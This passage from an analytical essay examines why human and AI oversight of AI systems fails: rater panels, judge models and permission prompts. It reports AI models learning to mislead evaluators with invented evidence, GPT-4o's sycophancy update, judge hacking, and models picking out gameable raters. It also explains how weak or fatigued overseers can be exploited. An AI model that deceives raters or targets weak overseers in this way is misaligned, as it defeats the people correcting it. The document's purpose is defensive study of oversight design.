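| Programming | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% | 90% |

People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was barely more often correct. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The evaluators were making an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that could pass every test an evaluator thought of and still be wrong.

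The models had no information about these evaluators, who had played no part in the training. As the condition predicts, the models' answers fooled them through weaknesses that most of them shared, so nobody needed to find the weakest reader in the group.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the effect. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. The software also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

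Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the reading task with the general reward and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model stopped gaming its reward. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, although the original paper doesn't mention it.

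The human error rates are still real measurements, but in the reading task they describe people judging a model that had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by sounding right. The corrected run suggests that a model will often learn to answer correctly when it can. That is less reassuring for tasks beyond the model's ability, which may be beyond its raters' ability too.

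### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

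OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift.

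Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment over the testers' and released the model. The trial measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so it was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release tested for it.

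This is better evidence than any simulation that approval from real users can make a model behave worse. It isn't evidence of targeting, because OpenAI describes a general change in the model's manner, which fits a weakness many users share.

### How quickly a judge gives way

Developers also use AI models as judges during training, and these are easier to study because they can score thousands of answers. Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by being right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using another model to judge whether each solution was correct without seeing the answer key.

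Wang tested 12 pairings of model and judge. The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairings with acceptance data, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In one accepted solution, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The best judge of the smaller model accepted 16% of the model's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training. The weakest judge from the same family went from accepting 45% to accepting 99%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. A judge's size did not reliably predict how hard it was to fool, since two other judges about as large as the best one ended up accepting 76% and 89% of wrong answers. An overseer's miss rate on ordinary work can therefore be far lower than its miss rate once a model has trained against it.

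One theory is that how soon a judge fails depends on how far its ability exceeds the model's. In Wang's main planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage failed 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the theory. How badly a judge was eventually fooled correlated with its own skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. But with only 12 pairings, Wang can't formally separate the two explanations.

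Rewarding the larger model for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five percentage points, so for that model the problem lay with the judges. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even with this reward. People may also differ from these judges, which never changed during training, because a person who notices a trick can start looking for it but can also get tired.

### Hiding the judge from the model

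The simulated therapy users were easy to target because the person in the conversation also gave the score. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its work, so it can learn only tricks that work on average across the pool.

Random assignment stops a model from steering its bad work to the weak reviewer, but the assignment must also be blind, meaning that nothing the model sees depends on who will judge. If the model is told who the reviewer is, it can behave well until the weak one comes up. Hiding the name isn't enough if the weak reviewer always works nights, because the model can use the time of day as a cue.

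Suppose the earlier pool of 50 reviewers scores outputs from 1 to 10, and every competent reviewer takes at least one point off for a certain bad behaviour. A gameable reviewer can add at most nine. With one gameable reviewer, misbehaving lowers the total across the pool by at least 49 − 9 = 40 points, so the model has no incentive to do it. With four, it lowers the total by at least 46 − 36 = 10 points, and with five, the gains could cancel the losses. Blind, random assignment therefore gives this scheme a worst-case guarantee against any four reviewers.

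The guarantee depends on the other reviewers taking off a point. Suppose a medical answer contains an error only a pharmacist would notice. Most reviewers give the answer the same score with or without the error, so *L* is zero for them. If no pharmacist is in the pool, training will reward the error as long as a single reviewer prefers the wrong answer, even if that reviewer's identity is hidden.

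Hiding the rater's identity from the model also fails when the rater takes part in the conversation. Williams and colleagues note that some of the raters behind Anthropic's 2022 data chatted with the models themselves. Leaving out their names would not have hidden them, since the models in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues could pick out gameable users from their writing style. A developer can instead have a second person rate the finished conversation. The model may still guess a good deal about the first person, but it can't use that to work out who will give the score. But the second person may not know whether the answer was useful to the person who asked.

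The same problem is hard to avoid when people approve an agent's actions, because the approver is usually the user who has been giving the agent instructions all day. Sending approval requests to someone outside the conversation would restore some of the protection.

Memory gives a model even more information about each user. OpenAI reported that stored memories of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individuals, but concedes that such a model would know which arguments and emotional appeals work best on a particular person. A reward model with a separate reliability parameter for each rater is less of a concern if developers use it only to correct the labels. If they also give the trained model the rater's profile,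 it can use that profile to identify raters who can be fooled.

Before training, developers can check whether the model's input reveals who will judge its output. They could build a classifier that gets exactly the same input and predicts the rater. If its predictions are no better than chance, the model probably has little information about the rater. If they are better, developers can take the rates at which the classifier flags weak and strong raters and compare them with the break-even ratio for their pool. To do this, they need some idea of which raters are weak.

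Blind assignment does not protect against a shared blind spot, a case on which many overseers fail together. In the formula, *p* is then close to one, so training rewards misbehavior whoever the judge is. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeable answers that would stop training from making the problem worse. To apply it, developers must already know that their raters overvalue agreement and be able to detect when a user's belief is false.

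## How many bad raters a panel can absorb

Blind, random assignment stops a model from sending its bad work to a weak reviewer, but some will still reach one by chance. A designer can limit the damage by assigning each case to several people and combining their verdicts.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem covers a choice between two answers, settled by majority vote. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that one member's mistake on a case makes nobody else's mistake more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows. If every member is right 60% of the time, a panel of five is right 68% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98%. But if every member is right only 40% of the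 time, the figures fall to 32% and 2%.

When members differ in competence, the accuracy of a very large panel's majority vote still approaches 100%, as long as the members' average accuracy stays clearly above 50% and their mistakes are independent. Adding members to a small panel can make it less accurate. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time outperforms a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, which is right only 79% of the time.

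### Five reviewers, some of them bad

Suppose that five reviewers judge each case, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.86\%$$

Replacing some of the five with bad members raises the error quickly:

| Bad members out of five | Majority error if they guess | Majority error if they are always wrong |
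|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 100% |

An always-wrong member is a realistic concern, because anyone who approves everything is wrong on every bad case. With one such member, the panel's miss rate is 5.2%. Its false alarm rate falls from 0.86% to 0.37%, because that member never rejects good work. Developers may well think the panel has improved, since their good work gets through more often.

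A majority vote needs at least 2*f* + 1 members to outvote *f* bad ones, since otherwise the bad members can tie or win. At exactly that size, the good members have a majority of one, so they must all be right. This is why a panel of five has an error rate of 27.1% when two of its members are always wrong. With the same two bad members, the error rate falls to 8.1% for a panel of seven, 2.6% for nine and 0.83% for eleven, which is about the rate for five good reviewers alone.

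Drawing the panel at random from a larger pool also helps. If five of 50 reviewers are always wrong and the rest are wrong 10% of the time, a single random reviewer is wrong 19% of the time, while a random panel of five is wrong 4.6% of the time. An AI system that could influence the draw would need only three of the bad reviewers on its panel to get everything approved.

### Averages and medians

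When reviewers give scores, the designer has to choose how to combine them. Suppose that five honest reviewers give an output 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10. The mean is 3.4 and the median, the middle score, is 3. Now replace the reviewers one at a time, starting with the harshest, with people who give everything a 10:

| Extreme reviewers | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 3 |
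| 1 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 10 | 6.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 10, 10, 10 | 7.8 | 10 |

If an output needs a 6 to pass, two extreme reviewers can raise the mean enough to pass it, but not the median. As long as bad reviewers are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest scores. Once they are a majority, they control the median completely, and it does worse than the mean.

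The median also gives no extra weight to a justified extreme score. If four reviewers give a medical answer an 8 and a pharmacist who has spotted a dangerous error gives it a 1, the median is 8. The mean is 6.6, so the objection at least lowers the score.

Ordinary RLHF is closer to taking a mean. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as combining raters' preferences through an implicit Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. A rater who wants one answer to win can therefore gain by ranking its closest rival last, below answers the rater thinks are worse.

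### Weighting members by their accuracy

If the designer knows each member's accuracy *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the most accurate way to combine yes-or-no verdicts is to give each member a weight equal to the log-odds of being right:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Raters who are right 60% and 90% of the time get weights of 0.41 and 2.2, and one who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so their vote counts in reverse.

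*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. If each vote is weighted by the log-odds that the expert is right, the best expert outweighs the other four together, so the panel is right 90% of the time.

However, this expert may be the weakest overseer on some kinds of cases. If a particular trick always fools them, the weighted panel will always be wrong too. A simple majority would still be right 52% of the time, because three of the other four experts could outvote them. So log-odds weights improve average accuracy but make the panel more dependent on one person. A designer who wants the panel to survive *f* failures could cap the weights so that no *f* members together hold half of the total weight.

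Someone also has to estimate the experts' accuracies. Abramowitz and colleagues study chairs who set the weights and make mistakes themselves. Each chair estimates an expert's accuracy from how often the two would agree. A chair who is right 60% of the time underestimates all five experts but ranks them correctly, and the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. If the chair were right 40% of the time, every weight would have the wrong sign, and the panel would be right 10% of the time. In their simulations, adding a second chair rarely helped, and in some cases having no chair was safer.

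### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating raters' accuracy from their votes alone. Huang and colleagues scored the raters in MultiPref with a version of it that alternates between estimating the true verdicts and the raters' accuracy.

Suppose that good and bad outputs are equally common, and that the program currently estimates Ana's accuracy at 90% and Ben's and Cal's at 60% each. Ana calls an output bad, while Ben and Cal call it good. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the output is bad and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is good, so the program calculates an 80% chance that it is bad. It then credits Ana with 0.8 of a correct answer and Ben and Cal with 0.2 each. After doing this for every case, it recalculates everyone's accuracy and starts again.

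Each round makes the votes at least as probable under the program's estimates as before, but the program can settle on a solution that is better than any close to it without being the best overall. A more serious problem is the assumption that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose three of five raters paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while the other two do their own work and are right 90% of the time. Because the three always agree, the program will estimate their accuracy at 100% and the two careful raters' accuracy at 66%, which is how often they match the chatbot. The combined verdicts will be right 70% of the time, less often than either careful rater alone.

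Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a mild version of this with nine AI judges that tended to make the same mistakes. On one dataset, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another, Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote by 0.8 percentage points.

### A few ratings from someone trustworthy

If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, ratings alone may not be enough. Suppose 30 of 100 raters are honest and another 30 work together. The second group can copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but shuffle which item gets which score. Its members then agree with each other exactly as much as the honest raters do, so no one can tell from the ratings which group is honest.

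Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a small number of trusted ratings can solve this problem. In their setting, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection. A share α of the raters is reliable, and the rest can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Their method works in three stages:

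1. Each rater scores a random selection of items.
2. A program estimates which items each rater would put at the top, using the fact that reliable raters have similar lists. There can be at most 1/α separate groups as large as the reliable one.
3. The manager rates some random items, and the program keeps the lists that fit those ratings best.

The manager rates items after everyone else has finished, so the colluding raters cannot adapt to those ratings.

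A simpler case shows why a few trusted ratings help so much. Suppose two groups of raters give opposite verdicts on some items, and a manager who is wrong 10% of the time checks five of them. The manager will side with the wrong group only 0.86% of the time, the same figure as for the panel of five.

If the manager wants the top share β of items, and will accept an average quality up to ε below the best possible (on a scale from 0 to 1), the number of ratings needed grows in proportion to

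$$\text{each rater: } \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \qquad\qquad \text{manager: } \frac{\ln(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

When there are as many raters as items, the number of ratings needed from the manager and from each rater doesn't depend on the size of the collection, but both numbers can still be very large. If 20% of raters are reliable, the target is the top 10% of items and ε is 0.1, the formulas give about 6,000 ratings for the manager and 12.5 million for each rater, before multiplying by unspecified constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' figure is probably higher than necessary. For now, the result is more useful as evidence of what is possible than as a practical method.

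The theorem also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager would. If the manager has a blind spot, the method will favour raters who share it. Because the guarantee covers average quality, a few terrible items can still get through, which may be acceptable when choosing training data but not when approving an agent's actions.

### Corrupted labels in RLHF

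Several papers adapt RLHF to tolerate a limited amount of bad data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that an attacker has corrupted a share ε of the dataset, and replaces an ordinary average used in training with one that a minority of extreme values cannot move far. The error bound at that step grows with the square root of ε, so reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% halves the bound. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to several agents learning together. It notes that the best possible guarantees in related problems get worse in direct proportion to ε.

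Other work limits the number of corrupted labels instead. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to reverse it, and can reverse at most *C* labels in total. The training program cannot get a second label on the same behaviour, and it needs an upper limit on *C* as an input.

The number of reversed labels needed to do serious damage is unclear. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading RLHF by adding false comparisons may take many of them, but also a newer attack that steers a model towards a chosen behaviour by reversing a small, carefully selected set of labels. The paper's own defence is for direct preference optimisation, a common training method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

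These limits apply to the share of labels that are corrupted, not the share of raters who are bad. Two bad raters out of 50 can corrupt 4% of the labels if everyone does equal work, but a single rater who supplies a fifth of the labels can corrupt 20%. A designer who wants a guarantee against *f* bad raters therefore has to cap how much each person, rather than each account, contributes.

### Raters who lie to get their way

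Some raters may understand the question but misreport their views to influence the model. Suppose Dina cares only about how detailed an answer is, and Emil only about how cautious it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If the developer adds up their honest preferences, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if Dina pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, A's total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so Dina gets the answer she prefers even though it is worthless to Emil.

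In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make one existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. They also show that any strategyproof method with *k* raters can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the benefit of the best possible model, or 1% with 100 raters.

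The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter lets that person's mistakes take full effect, and it goes badly if the other 99 want the opposite.

To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues weaken the requirement and add assumptions. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, then takes the median across raters for each quality separately. If a third rater agrees with Emil, the median weight on caution is 1 no matter how much Dina exaggerates. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

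With *d* qualities and *n* comparisons from each of *k* raters, a rater's gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). The model falls short of the best possible by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The proof assumes that raters' preferences are weighted sums of known qualities, that training can adjust each quality independently, and that every rater's comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. Leaving out constants, 12 qualities require 1,200 raters to bring the first term down to 0.1, and 1.7 billion comparisons from each rater to bring the second down to 0.1. Reward models built on language models use far more than 12 features; Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF lists 4,096 for one small model. The method may work better in practice than this upper limit suggests, but the proof offers little assurance at realistic sizes.

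*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a more favourable case. RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if raters always give the same answer to the same question and can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. Raters who are nearly always consistent come close to this case. Real raters may be less consistent than that, since Ghafouri and colleagues often found people contradicting themselves.

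Even with honest raters, whoever assigns the work can influence the result. Suppose one rater is strict about health answers and another about political ones. Giving each rater the topic they are strict about produces more "unsafe" labels than swapping the topics, for the same workload. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this in *Feedback Gerrymandering* using existing judgements of chatbot safety from 104 people. Each person judged three responses, and each response had three judges, with fixed numbers of men and women. In one version, a model trained on labels from steered assignments flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past judgements. In a second version, with different responses, the figures were 5% and 0%.

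Steering also worked in both directions on ratings of hazards in road videos, though the effects were smaller. Fixing some assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements narrowed the gap between the two directions. Assignments should therefore not depend on raters' histories, and they should also be hidden from the model.

### Blind spots that everyone shares

If every member of a panel fails on a share *c* of cases, the panel's error is

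$$c + (1-c)\,e$$

where *e* is its error on the remaining cases. Adding members can bring *e* close to zero but leaves *c* unchanged.

Suppose five reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, as before, but half of each reviewer's errors fall on the same 5% of cases, where all five are wrong. The majority is now wrong 5.1% of the time instead of 0.86%, and even a panel of a thousand would be wrong 5% of the time. Checking each reviewer's error rate would not reveal the difference, because it is 10% in both panels.

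A blind spot can make a large panel fail without affecting everyone on it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error approaches the share of cases on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. If 60% of the people in a pool fall for a trick, one randomly chosen reviewer has a 40% chance of catching it, but a large panel will almost always miss it.

The paper also gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth. If γ is the correlation between two members' errors, *n* members are worth

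$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

votes, which can never exceed 1/γ. In the example, γ is 0.47, so the five reviewers are worth 1.7 independent votes, and no number of similar people would be worth more than 2.1.

Kohli applied the same formula to nine AI judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%.

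Using one judge from each company did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the judges' votes by their known accuracy barely improved on a simple majority.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using another set of models. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, an infinitely large committee would still be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated. Changing the number of votes required for approval can reduce misses by allowing more false alarms, or the reverse, but it cannot eliminate both.

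People may be more independent than this. Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the study treated the majority human answer as correct, so a mistake shared by most raters would have counted as a right answer. The estimate therefore leaves out the blind spots most raters share, which matter most here.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Reviewers who all read the same misleading answer have a common reason to be wrong, so their errors are not independent across cases. Considering only that answer removes this source of dependence, but most reviewers may be more likely to be wrong than right on it. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a large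 group can still reach the right answer if the average correlation between members becomes small as the group grows. An oversight panel therefore needs people who fail on different cases, and hiring more people with the same training is unlikely to achieve that.

### Unusual raters and legitimate minorities

Most of these methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability, so they may discount people who disagree for good reasons. Suppose five of 100 raters belong to a religious minority and are the only ones who notice that a joke insults it. Taking the median would discard their low scores. If this happens often enough, the Dawid-Skene method will classify the five as unreliable and give their votes less weight on other subjects too. Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that raters who don't broadly share the manager's ranking should count as reliable at all. Their doubt seems reasonable when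 raters are spotting spam, but much less so when they are judging whether something is insulting.

One reply is that equal votes would not help five people against 95 either. Averaging scores would give the five some influence, but it would give five people with a grudge just as much. Ratings alone are not always enough to tell the two groups apart, for the same reason that the manager in the earlier example could not identify the honest raters without checking some items.

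Designers can repeat questions to help separate settled minority views from guesses. They can also measure reliability only on questions with known answers, leaving matters of taste out of the score. Neither check would catch a consistent, well-informed rater who wants to mislead the model, but both are fairer than judging raters by how often they agree with the rest of the panel.

Another option, suggested in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, is to represent differences between raters explicitly, so that an attacker cannot exploit the average, and to collect richer labels than a choice between two answers. A developer could take the median within each community and give each community a fixed share of the final decision. A bad rater could then distort only one community's median. However, smaller groups can absorb fewer bad raters, and three people would be enough to take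 over a group of five. Someone with a borrowed account could also claim to belong to a group they know nothing about.

Methods designed to protect whoever would be worst off under the final model have a similar weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters can manipulate one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, by misreporting their preferences.

Huang and colleagues give less weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. An evenly split pair can get as little as half the weight of a unanimous one. This reduces the majority's influence on contested questions, but it does little for a minority whose members already have low reliability scores, because their dissent barely counts as disagreement.

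When a panel approves answers, its designer can give a lone objection more weight than a lone approval. If only the pharmacist says a medical answer is dangerous, a second look is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. But if five reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of good cases, independently of one another, at least one will object to about 41% of good cases, and someone will have to review all of those again.

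## What happens to attention when approvals become routine

The panel calculations gave each reviewer a fixed miss rate, such as 10%. A real reviewer's miss rate also depends on what they have been reviewing. Someone who would spot a destructive command in a quiz may approve it after reviewing a hundred harmless ones.

Suppose an agent asks permission 100 times a day, one request in a thousand is dangerous, and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. A user who reads every request spends 33 minutes a day on it and finds, on average, one dangerous request every ten days, after about five and a half hours of reading. On about 90% of days there is no dangerous request, so a user who approves everything unread gets the same result and saves the 33 minutes.

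Approving requests without reading them may be reasonable if the worst the agent could do is lose an hour's work, but it is a terrible policy if the agent can reach a customer database. The two cases feel the same to the person approving until something goes wrong.

Extra requests can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imagined safety filters, one that sends a person five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The busier filter's routine requests use up the attention that the dangerous one needs, though most people would expect that filter to be safer. Habit also makes approvals a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that stops asking about anything a user has approved often enough would treat that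 fatigue as consent.

### One dangerous command per tester

Before making automatic review the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with human review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

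The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
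| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The drop could reflect fatigue or differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early.

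The design also hides how much the testers differed. The average could be 13.6% because about one tester in seven was careful every time and the rest never looked, or because everyone looked at about one prompt in seven. In the first case, the weakest overseer misses everything. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to test each person with several planted cases.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many also avoid the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules broad enough to let almost any command through, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

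There are good reasons to treat the 13.6% figure with caution. Anthropic was testing its own replacement for manual review, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer on a real project, although knowing they were being watched may have made them more careful. The results also don't include false alarm rates, which matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100%.

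An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills that gap. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the August experiment makes it doubtful that many people do.

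Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The difference suggests the same conclusion, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists knew long before AI agents existed that people are bad at watching for something to go wrong. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

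People miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did, because they had learned to give up sooner. Rest would help with the effects of a long watch but not with those of rarity, since a fresh reviewer still faces the same run of harmless requests.

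In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on people who monitor machines. It found that in settings from air traffic control to industrial monitoring, the less often a system fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does.

Making an AI system safer can still reduce the total number of misses, because there are fewer dangerous cases to miss. At the rates in the tool experiment, 100 pictures produce 3.5 misses when they contain 50 tools, and 0.3 when tools are rare. But a test full of dangerous cases will make the human safeguard look stronger than it is.

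### Whether expertise protects

Radiologists spend years learning to spot rare problems in images, but they are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked, using the standard scale. Each X-ray came with a rating that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

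| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. It was possible to tell which readers depended on the suggestions only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced group then got more than half of the images wrong.

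All of the readings came with AI suggestions, so the experiment does not show how well the same people would have done without them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, which makes the figures hard to apply to a real product. The AI's error rate in the main set was also high, at 30%, and readers who noticed that might have grown more suspicious than users of a system that rarely fails.

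Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI product and once without it. The AI raised a false alarm on half of the scans. Inexperienced readers were certain that nothing was wrong at the falsely flagged spots in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times.

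Expertise seems to have protected them completely, though there were only three readers in each group. The errors were also all false alarms, which give an expert something specific to check and dismiss. An overseer approving an agent's actions has to notice dangers that nothing has flagged. Many of the readers told Kim and colleagues they assumed the software was tuned to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook.

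In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback also lowered accuracy more among students (9.6%) than among qualified radiographers (4.3%). When trainee radiologists in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* put a breast image in the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

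So expertise offers some protection against being misled. Whether it protects against not looking is much less clear, because experienced reviewers have also seen a long record of harmless approvals. According to usage data reported by The Decoder, new Claude Code users let everything through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. Some of that may be well-founded trust, but it means the most capable reviewers see fewer of the requests.

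### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated from in-car video that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed a lap later. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB considered enough to prevent the crash.

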